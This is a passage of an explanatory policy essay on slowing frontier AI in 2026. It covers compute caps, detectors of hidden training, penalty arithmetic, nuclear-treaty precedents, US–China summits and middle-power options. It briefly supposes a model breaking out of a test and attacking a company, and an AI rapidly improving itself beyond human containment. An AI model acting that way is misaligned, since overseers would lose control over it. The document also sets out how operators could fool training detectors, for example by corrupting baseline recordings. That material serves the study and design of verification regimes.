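| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Power | Visible signs |
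|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 10 MW | Far more cooling equipment than a building of that size normally has |
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 1 MW | Coolers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 8 years | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container |

Governments would start by counting chips. New ones are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

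Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but its search for the buildings that house them, which was limited to large sites, has located only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but 1% of them would be enough to break the cap in a month.

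Owners would then report what their chips were doing, and inspectors would check. If the owner of a data centre with 10,000 chips declared that they were only used to answer customers' questions, the owner would have to show that the chips had not spent any 29 days of the year on training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Inspectors also can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a model or running one, so they would need instruments between visits.

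### Instruments for catching hidden training

During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Their power use rises and falls with this cycle. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to test whether a meter on a building's electricity supply could detect the cycle. Its rhythm drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and delays the rest, so they adapted a sonar method for tracking a signal whose rhythm changes. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no effort to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

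They then simulated eight ways of hiding training, and only one worked. An operator who varied the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree could conceal training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, this trick also took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result, which would partly slow the operator's own progress. The detection method has not yet been tested in a real data centre, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can trigger false alarms.

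Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a more precise instrument on an Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor to the chip's power cable and recorded 23 hours of current. He trained his detector only on permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else, so inspectors would not have to guess in advance how someone might cheat. It caught all 188 episodes in which he mixed training into ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

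One false alarm in 8.8 hours is excellent for one chip. At the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once, but they would need a rule for doing so without missing smaller runs.

Kimpson also found a way to defeat the detector. Inspectors first have to record examples of permitted work, and an operator can secretly train a model during the recording. In one test, adding a minute and a half of training to the recordings that set the alarm threshold was enough to keep the detector from catching a hidden training run. Ordinary training still set off the alarm more than 99% of the time, so inspectors who tested the detector with ordinary training would have thought it was working. Inspectors would therefore need to control what the chips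 were doing while they made the recordings.

Power readings show that a chip is training, but not what it is training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a system that could find out without handing over a company's secrets:

1. Devices on the network cables record the data going in and out of the servers.
2. The inspectors receive only a "hash" of each piece of data, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it. The operator keeps the data.
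3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the codes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data.
4. Isolated computers check what the servers were doing and report only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

Because the operator doesn't know which moments the inspectors will pick, any false record might be the one they check. But neither China nor the United States would trust monitoring chips made by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a working draft, proposes a recording device for this situation. It would have several simple devices from different suppliers repeat the same calculation, then compare the results. The draft aims for a system that governments could add to existing data centres within months, at less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors. Nobody has yet shown that the whole system works.

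### How heavy the penalty has to be

No inspection system catches everyone, so an agreement has to make cheating a bad bet. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* takes its condition for this from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a secret training run is worth 1 to a government that has a 25% chance of getting caught. On average the government gains 1 − 0.25 × penalty, so the penalty has to be above 4 for the run to be a loss. If inspectors could also destroy the model when they found it, the government would keep the gain only 75% of the time, and any penalty above 3 would be enough.

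Better detection reduces the penalty needed. At the 87% detection rate that Kimpson and colleagues found for their hardest case, the penalty needs to be only about 1.15. At a small secret site where the chance of detection is 5%, it would have to exceed 20. Four independent checks, each with a 25% chance of catching a cheat, together succeed 68% of the time, which lowers the necessary penalty to about 1.5. But checks aren't independent if the same trick, such as a corrupted recording, defeats all of them.

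The source of a large enough penalty is less clear. The obvious penalty is for the other side to resume racing, but in the prisoner's dilemma table above the cheat would lose only one point a round, so the retaliation would have to last more than four rounds. Governments could add trade sanctions or cut off the supply of chips. But a government that believed AGI would give it permanent dominance might value the gain at 100, and would need to fear a penalty above 400. Nobody could impose that on a country that had already won, so inspectors would have to catch the cheat before it finished the model. That makes the speed of detection as important as its reliability.

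Heavy penalties also make mistakes more dangerous. A mismatch in the records might come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If the parties treat every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse, but if they accept every excuse, a cheater can always blame the equipment. The working draft recommends agreeing beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or intent.

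### What a compute cap would miss

Even a cap that everyone obeyed would not stop the algorithmic progress Kaplan described. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train would take only 10²⁵. To hold capabilities where they were, governments would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁴ operations, which a site with 1,000 chips could perform in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail as the cap falls. By one estimate they cite, 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts.

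A cheat could also split a training run across several smaller sites. Ten sites with 1,000 chips each have the same compute as one site with 10,000, and none would stand out from the air. Training across distant sites is less efficient because the chips have to exchange results over slower connections, but researchers are working on methods that need less communication. Some proposals would therefore restrict that research as well as the training runs.

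In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) looks at how governments could police research itself. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. He cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that needed fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every cluster that small. But scale-dependent methods, like the one in Davidson's example, need larger experiments, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

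Scher lists 28 measures, many of which depend more on people than on machines. He estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Governments could reward informants, as the American financial regulator does by paying them 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. Inspectors could work permanently inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. He roughly guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, mostly because companies and investors tend to obey the law. These measures are far more intrusive than a meter on a power cable, and most would affect people who had done nothing wrong.

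AI systems that do research are even harder to police. They can't be usefully interviewed, anyone can copy them, and the smaller ones run on ordinary computers. An AI system designing its successor draws power much like one answering customers' questions, since both are running a finished model. Inspectors would have to examine what the systems were writing, which is one of the measures on Scher's list. He says that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people. But if Amodei is right about closing the loop, this gap in enforcement will become the most important one within a few years.

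### The comparison with nuclear weapons

CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War nuclear treaties. Nuclear inspectors look for special materials in large plants, and tiny traces of uranium can reveal a secret programme, but a deleted training run leaves no such traces. Chips also have many legitimate uses, and an inspector with enough access to check a model may be able to steal it. Scher agrees that AI research seems harder to detect than past weapons programmes.

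The usual reply is that an AI agreement could control compute the way nuclear agreements control uranium. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) sets out the case that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of compute, and that large data centres are much easier to monitor than data or algorithms. The supply of advanced chips is also highly concentrated. Inspectors can monitor chips while they run, so they may catch a violation as it happens.

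This reply is convincing for large data centres and weak for small ones. Kaplan's figures on training compute make the reply weaker than it was in 2025. But a slowdown can tolerate some cheating as long as the cheat can't gain much. A government that hid 1,000 chips for nine months could break the cap of 10²⁵, but it would be competing with countries that could openly use far more compute for everything the agreement allowed. Small violations add up over time, so inspectors could more easily protect the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September than a ten-year delay.

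Nuclear and chemical weapons agreements also offer useful precedents. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines accounts of declared nuclear material with inspections, cameras and satellite images, so a country that cheats has to evade all of these checks. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used that right, which suggests that governments may hesitate to accuse one another even when the rules allow it.

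### The employees who asked for the tools

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world lacks the means to control the pace of AI development, and asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The statement had more than 1,100 signatories that day, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* (2026), and 1,224 within a day or so, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

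The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but were worried about where the technology was going. They wanted to have the option of slowing down later. This made the statement easy to sign, and senior people signed it, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Mowshowitz names two senior signatories from Google DeepMind, but Hassabis is not on his list.

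The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of the staff at Google and DeepMind, according to an early count that Mowshowitz reproduces, which used rough staff totals from LinkedIn. Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the wording was too soft. He objected in particular to the idea that time for "security measures" would help, because he doubts that any human security could contain an AI that was rapidly improving itself.

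By signing, Amodei asked the government to help remove the obstacle he had named at Davos. He gave up little by signing, but building the tools is a practical step that can be taken before anyone agrees to use them. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with a consortium of the government's AI testing centre and the industry, which would develop verification technology and coordinate the construction of a "fully verifiable data center".

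### The call for a "verified slowdown"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and five colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a much more definite proposal, *AI 2040*, the same month. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario "Plan A" because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, the group urges the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would develop AI gradually and in the open.

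Their plan would use many of the methods described above. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would run software that let either China or the United States stop them at any time. That would supply part of the missing penalty, since each government could stop the other's registered computers without going to war. It would also let either government shut down a large part of the world economy during an unrelated dispute. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could check their work.

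Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause in frontier research. But the economy would still roughly double every year under it, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. The plan would therefore give researchers the time that Hassabis and Amodei wanted for technical safety, but would do little to help society adjust, as Hassabis also wanted.

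*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the authors, discusses what could still go wrong. A government might run a secret project, or the deal might break down, which the author considers the bigger and more neglected danger. The group suggests preparing for a breakdown with "mutually assured compute destruction", which would leave each side able to destroy the other's computers if the deal failed. Better meters can't prevent a breakdown, because they help reveal secret violations, and a government that abandons the agreement would be doing so openly.

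## The argument that governments are in no state to help

A slowdown that covers both the United States and China needs governments that will sign an agreement and keep it. Shakeel Hashim, who edits Transformer, argued in the week of the Davos meeting that there were too few of them. He believed that Hassabis and Amodei would slow down if their rivals did, and described them as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma and "crying out for someone — anyone — to step in". In his view, only governments working together could do that, but the international order was collapsing and any agreement that relied on the United States to keep its word looked out of reach. Coordination was coming to seem like "a pipe dream", he wrote, just as the executives said they were about to build something immensely powerful.

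Hashim credited the executives with more willingness to pause than they had expressed. Hassabis had said he thought he would support a pause that every rival joined, but Amodei had promised nothing. Others in the industry have since gone further. In September Sam Altman asked the American government to help coordinate a slowdown, and suggested that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*. A company risks little by asking, but refusing would be embarrassing if the government then agreed.

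Hashim's claim that only governments acting together can help is too strong. Washington could limit research at American companies, or exempt them from competition law, without consulting Beijing. The American lead is long enough to allow a delay of about six months. A delay of several years, like the one Amodei wished for on stage, would require China's cooperation unless a chip blockade worked far better than it has so far.

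### Carney's speech

Hashim's main evidence that the international order was breaking down came from Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who spoke at Davos the same day as Hassabis and Amodei. President Trump was then threatening allies with tariffs and pushing to acquire Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member, according to Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney's speech to World Economic Forum*.

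"We are in the midst of a rupture, not a transition," Carney said in *Davos 2026* (Carney, 2026), the Forum's transcript. He said great powers had begun to use tariffs, financial systems and supply chains to coerce other countries. He retold the Czech dissident Václav Havel's story of a greengrocer under communism who puts a sign reading "Workers of the world unite" in his window to avoid trouble, though he doesn't believe it. Carney thought countries like his had done the same when they praised a rules-based order, knowing that the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them, and he called for an end to the pretence.

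In his speech, Carney opposed tariffs over Greenland but never mentioned Trump by name. The historian Adam Tooze noticed this, but in *From transition to rupture* he called the speech "by far the most weighty reaction" from any head of government to the crisis. Berry and Shelton (2026) reported in *Canada's Carney says world order 'in the midst of a rupture'* that Trump was unimpressed.

Carney's speech supports Hashim's argument less well than it seems. When Hashim quoted Carney's warning that multilateral institutions were under threat, he left out Carney's examples of the World Trade Organization, the United Nations and the COP climate conferences. The United States and China can negotiate about AI without any of these, though an agreement might need inspectors whom both sides accept, and a healthy United Nations would be a natural place to find them. Carney himself said that great powers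 were able "to go it alone" for now, and he was worried about the countries that couldn't.

Carney still wanted countries to cooperate, through different coalitions for different problems, including one of democracies working on AI. He had just concluded a new strategic partnership with China.

Hashim's argument about trust was stronger. Trump was putting pressure on Denmark, which the United States has promised to defend, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask how he would treat a promise to a rival. He had also already taken the United States out of the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Verification would not have helped Iran, because the United States left openly.

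The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists shared Hashim's pessimism. That month it moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to catastrophe, to 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's president, Alexandra Bell, said that "cooperation is on the decline", according to the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken*.

### Bengio's reply and the test ban of 1963

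The day after Carney's speech, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a more hopeful argument at a Davos roundtable. Bengio now runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI designs. He directed his argument at people who cite the race with China as a reason not to regulate American companies, not at Hashim.

Bengio said that the Chinese "don't want to create a global monster AI" and don't want anyone using AI for biological weapons or cyberattacks on their soil, according to TIME, which hosted the discussion. He argued that China and the United States therefore had an interest in coordinating, if they could see past the competition. The United States and the Soviet Union, he noted, had coordinated on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He made the same case in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*: "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa,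 right?"

If Bengio is right, a danger that both rivals fear is enough for them to reach an agreement, even without friendship or a healthy international order. He didn't name a treaty, but the Partial Test Ban Treaty is a good test of his comparison. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis brought the world close to nuclear war.

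Their first attempt to stop nuclear testing had failed. In November 1958 the three countries began a voluntary pause, without a treaty or inspections. It lasted until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later. Meanwhile, talks about a permanent ban on all tests were stuck on verification. An underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit at least seven suspicious sites a year, but Moscow would allow no more than three.

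The missile crisis frightened both leaders, and some of their messages during it took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. In July their negotiators met in Moscow and finished the treaty in less than two weeks, because they left out underground tests, which they couldn't agree how to check. The treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory.

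This supports Bengio's main point. The two governments were hostile and distrusted each other, but they shared a fear and had a way to check compliance. The treaty is much less encouraging for anyone who wants to slow AI down, because it did not slow the arms race. The United States conducted about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as before it, all of them underground. China refused to sign and exploded its first bomb fourteen months later.

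Governments that followed this example with AI would restrict what they could see from outside, such as very large data centres, and leave small research experiments alone. They would also start with dangers that neither Washington nor Beijing wants, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon. Radioactive fallout was a danger of this kind. Speed is different, because each government hopes to benefit from being ahead. The treaty therefore makes Hassabis's minimum safety standards look more achievable than the five to ten years Amodei wished for. The closest parallel to a conditional pause in this history is the voluntary pause of 1958, which broke down.

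But the comparison is imperfect, because the nuclear powers could stop poisoning the air without building fewer bombs. If racing is what makes AI hard to control, as both Hassabis and Amodei suggested at Davos, governments can't remove the danger without slowing development.

### Three summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. At the first summit, in Beijing, they agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing on AI, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

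In July Reuters reported that American and Chinese officials would hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. These would be their first AI talks since Trump returned to office, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it was afraid of losing, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month, according to Asia Times. Anyone in Beijing who believed this would see an American offer to slow down as a sign that China should keep going.

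Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda by September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on communications for military crises. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

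According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he expected the next round to lead to the two countries sharing methods for testing AI models and alerting each other directly to serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version of the report, specifies that he meant tests of advanced models "before their release". This is close to what Hassabis had asked for at Davos, but he wanted minimum standards, whereas a government that only exchanges good practice is free to ignore it.

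A week after Bessent's speech, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese model broke out of a test and attacked an American company, for example, it isn't clear whether China would have to report it, or how soon.

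Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". But jacquesthibs (2026) observed on LessWrong, in *Trump on superintelligence*, that China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Without an agreed text, it is hard to know what either leader has promised.

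These results are modest, but they count against Hashim's view that a broken international order puts coordination out of reach. The two governments negotiated directly, as the nuclear powers had in 1963, despite American chip restrictions, which Washington tightened three days before the Shenzhen meeting. They have now agreed on something like the 1963 hotline. The test ban followed the hotline agreement by less than seven weeks, but negotiators had already worked on the ban for years. Nobody has reported that American and Chinese officials have begun negotiating a limit on AI development.

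Relations could also get worse quickly. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that the chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would all test the new goodwill. A slowdown of several years would have to survive many disputes like these. Hashim's doubts that an agreement would last are therefore still reasonable, even though he underestimated how much the two governments could agree on.

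### Neither government wanted to slow down

The bigger obstacle in 2026 was that the US and Chinese governments both rejected a slowdown when the AI companies asked for one. Hashim hardly discussed this, and wrote as though governments might help if they were less divided and distracted.

Amodei published his essay on pacing on 12 September. Trump responded that warnings about AI were exaggerated and blamed "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and "Whoever wins AI, wins!" Forlini also describes Trump's phone call to Jensen Huang, then still the head of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Huang put him on speaker, and Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress".

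China's foreign ministry was no more welcoming. On the day of Trump's post, its spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper the global governance of AI. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Forlini that Xi saw AI as a once-in-a-lifetime chance to change the balance of technological power and did not need American permission to speed up or slow down. Brosi Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, thought Amodei was trying to keep a vanishing lead.

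Amodei had given grounds for that suspicion. In the same week, he asked China to accept a limit on the pace of AI development and repeated that the United States should not sell it advanced chips. He may be right on both points, but a Chinese official could reasonably point out that the limit would preserve the American lead and withholding chips would extend it.

Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026) predicted in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but narrower cooperation on the worst risks was possible. That is roughly what happened. Hashim was right that no slowdown was coming, but this was mostly because neither leader wanted one.

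The distinction matters because leaders can change their minds faster than anyone can rebuild an international order. A disaster might change their minds, as the Cuban missile crisis changed Kennedy's and Khrushchev's. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought that major safety laws or global cooperation were unlikely before a serious incident. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was evidently not serious enough, since Trump and Guo made their statements afterwards.

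By November both governments sounded more worried. Trump had said in September that the country needed no guardrails except himself, but he was now talking about joint guardrails and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". China's state planning agency announced on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng.

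On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to a post by jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

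The *Qiushi* essay is still good evidence for Bengio's claim that both countries fear the same thing, and it makes it more likely that they are in an assurance game. But Chinese companies are moving towards the danger the essay describes. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Beijing seems to want safety standards for AI but no limit on the pace of development.

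Bessent took a similar view on 20 November. He said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He and Trump were willing to discuss with China how to use AI safely, but not how fast to build it.

### The American midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but mostly on jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Voters who are angry about power bills do not necessarily want AGI delayed. Transformer judged after the election that AI had decided few races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

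A new law could do part of what Hashim thought only governments acting together could do. Congress could limit how fast every American company develops AI without any agreement with China. But the law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. Congress is also slow, and *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, says that most institutions, including governments, can't keep up with AI.

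The president's opposition matters more if Amodei's forecast is more accurate than Hassabis's. Amodei's forecast of one to two years ends in January 2028, a year before Trump leaves office, so a slowdown imposed by law would almost certainly need Trump's consent. Under Hassabis's forecast of five to ten years, at least one later president would have time to reconsider.

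## The argument that middle powers could organise a slowdown

Neither Trump nor Xi wanted to slow AI development in 2026, so some writers hoped other countries could start a slowdown. At Davos, Carney had called on middle powers, states with diplomatic or economic weight other than the United States and China, to act together. A month later, Capri (2026) applied the idea to AI safety in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*

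Capri, who teaches at the National University of Singapore's business school, thought both superpowers had put their own advantage first and that the job of keeping AI safe now fell to "a reluctant coalition of middle-tier countries". He put Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries at its core, with Australia, Canada and Japan in important roles, and did not include Singapore.

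He also did not ask these countries to slow AI down. He wanted them to build new institutions run by well-paid experts, agree on rules for transparency and testing, and deal directly with the American AI companies. He hoped they would keep trying to involve China, but he expected old alliances and distrust of Beijing to lead them to work with Silicon Valley first. Such a coalition might make AI safer, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a neutral arbiter.

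Capri's best legal precedent is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, which Canada, Japan and Britain signed early. However, it excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet in use, so it covers neither the arms race that worries Capri nor the work that a slowdown would have to limit.

In September, two articles in Singapore's Business Times discussed the pace of AI development. In *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, Miailhe (2026) argued that controlling the pace of frontier AI requires international coordination. Miailhe founded AI Safety Connect, which organises international meetings on AI safety. He noted that nine of the twelve leading AI companies had set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition grew.

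Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026), who work at the Singapore AI Safety Hub, wrote in *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* that coordinated pacing "at a global scale is possible" if all sides trust the mechanisms for verifying it. They welcomed Amodei's and Altman's support for putting outside auditors inside their companies, but thought that self-policing could not resolve the conflict between safety and profit. They believed Singapore could host the talks and serve as a testbed.

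The other two of the four steps middle powers might take involve pressure. They could set terms for access to their markets, and they could restrict supplies to chip makers.

| Action | States best placed to do it | Likely effect on the American or Chinese pace |
|---|---|---|
| Host talks | Singapore, Switzerland, Finland | None unless both governments want a deal |
| Supply testing and verification | Britain, Singapore, Japan | Makes a slowdown easier to agree |
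| Set terms of market access | The European Union | Some in the United States, little in China |
| Restrict chip supplies | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Large in both countries, if all three took part |

### Hosting talks

President Tharman Shanmugaratnam of Singapore made the case for small countries as hosts in an interview at Davos. His office, the Istana, published it as *AI, the Challenge of Mass Prosperity, and Global Disorder* (2026). The year before, Singapore had brought together hundreds of scientists, including leading ones from both the United States and China. Tharman said it was no longer easy for the two countries to do this between themselves. Asked whether Beijing or Washington had objected behind the scenes, he answered, "Not at all."

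A neutral host is useful for scientists, who may struggle to get visas or permission to visit the rival country. Presidents need one less, and Trump and Xi held all three of their 2026 meetings without one. A host also has little control over the outcome. Singapore staged the first summit between Trump and Kim Jong Un in 2018, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons.

A host can also write the first draft of an agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* accepts that middle powers cannot enforce a pause, but argues that they can propose standards that two distrustful rivals would never propose to each other. Eight non-aligned countries tried this during the nuclear test-ban talks in April 1962, when they offered a compromise on inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to discuss it, then disagreed over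 whether it made inspections compulsory. The treaty they signed the next year avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests.

The Institute's argument also depends on the kind of standard proposed. It expects rivals to adopt these limits because each one "serves its adopter regardless of what rivals do". Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons and protecting models from theft both fit that description. Slowing down does not, because in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game a side that slows alone gets its worst result. A neutral draft could help two governments that already wanted to slow down together and were afraid to ask first, but it wouldn't make unwilling governments want to slow down.

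### Supplying verification

Verification is a better job for outsiders, since neither superpower would trust monitoring equipment made by the other. Nuclear test monitoring is a good precedent. In 1976, on Sweden's initiative, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries. Over about twenty years, they worked out how a worldwide network of stations could detect underground explosions and ran large trials of it. Negotiators drew on this work for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

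The Swedish example suggests that middle powers should build the tools before anyone agrees to use them, as the AI employees asked Washington to do in July. However, the United States and China signed the 1996 treaty but never ratified it, and it has not entered into force. Twenty years is also too long if AGI is one to ten years away.

Singapore could start small by testing the power meter that Kimpson and his colleagues designed to detect hidden training. The meter has been tested only in simulations, and Singapore has dozens of data centres in one small jurisdiction. Its government could pay an operator to install the meter, then invite American and Chinese engineers to try to hide training from it. Both sides would learn how far they could trust the device without letting a rival into their own data centres.

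Britain is the strongest candidate to test models, because its AI Security Institute already examines leading American ones. But Britain is a close American ally, and China might prefer a tester from a country that is not. Several institutes could run the same tests separately and compare results.

This would make each country more confident that the other had slowed, but it would not by itself slow either one. An inspector from a middle power could report a violation but not punish it.

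### Setting terms of market access

At a panel in New Delhi in February, the former American diplomat Eileen Donahoe argued that middle powers could shape AI through pooled resources, market influence and new kinds of regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Tharman thought Europe had leverage because it is a major market for AI. The European Union has about 450 million people and already regulates the most capable general-purpose models sold there. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks.

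The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of such models. By the end of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, which would make the maximum fine about $300 million. The company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its revenue has grown since 2025, so the fine would now be larger, but keeping a model off the market is still a stronger sanction, because a company in a hurry could treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

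Even that applies to releases, as Hassabis's proposed American standards body would. To affect the pace of development, Europe would have to make access to its market depend on what a company does at home. It could admit only models from developers whose auditors confirm that they spend no more than a fixed share of their compute on capabilities research. A company that earned a fifth of its revenue in Europe would then have to choose between that revenue and its research speed. If it thought the first company to reach AGI would take most of the world market, it would probably give up Europe for a while. Meta did this on a smaller scale in 2024, when it kept a new model out of the European Union and blamed the rules.

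Such a condition would affect Chinese companies less. They have a large home market, and many publish models that anyone can download, so a regulator cannot easily stop Europeans from using them. If the terms slowed only American companies, they would help China catch up, and the US government would reasonably object.

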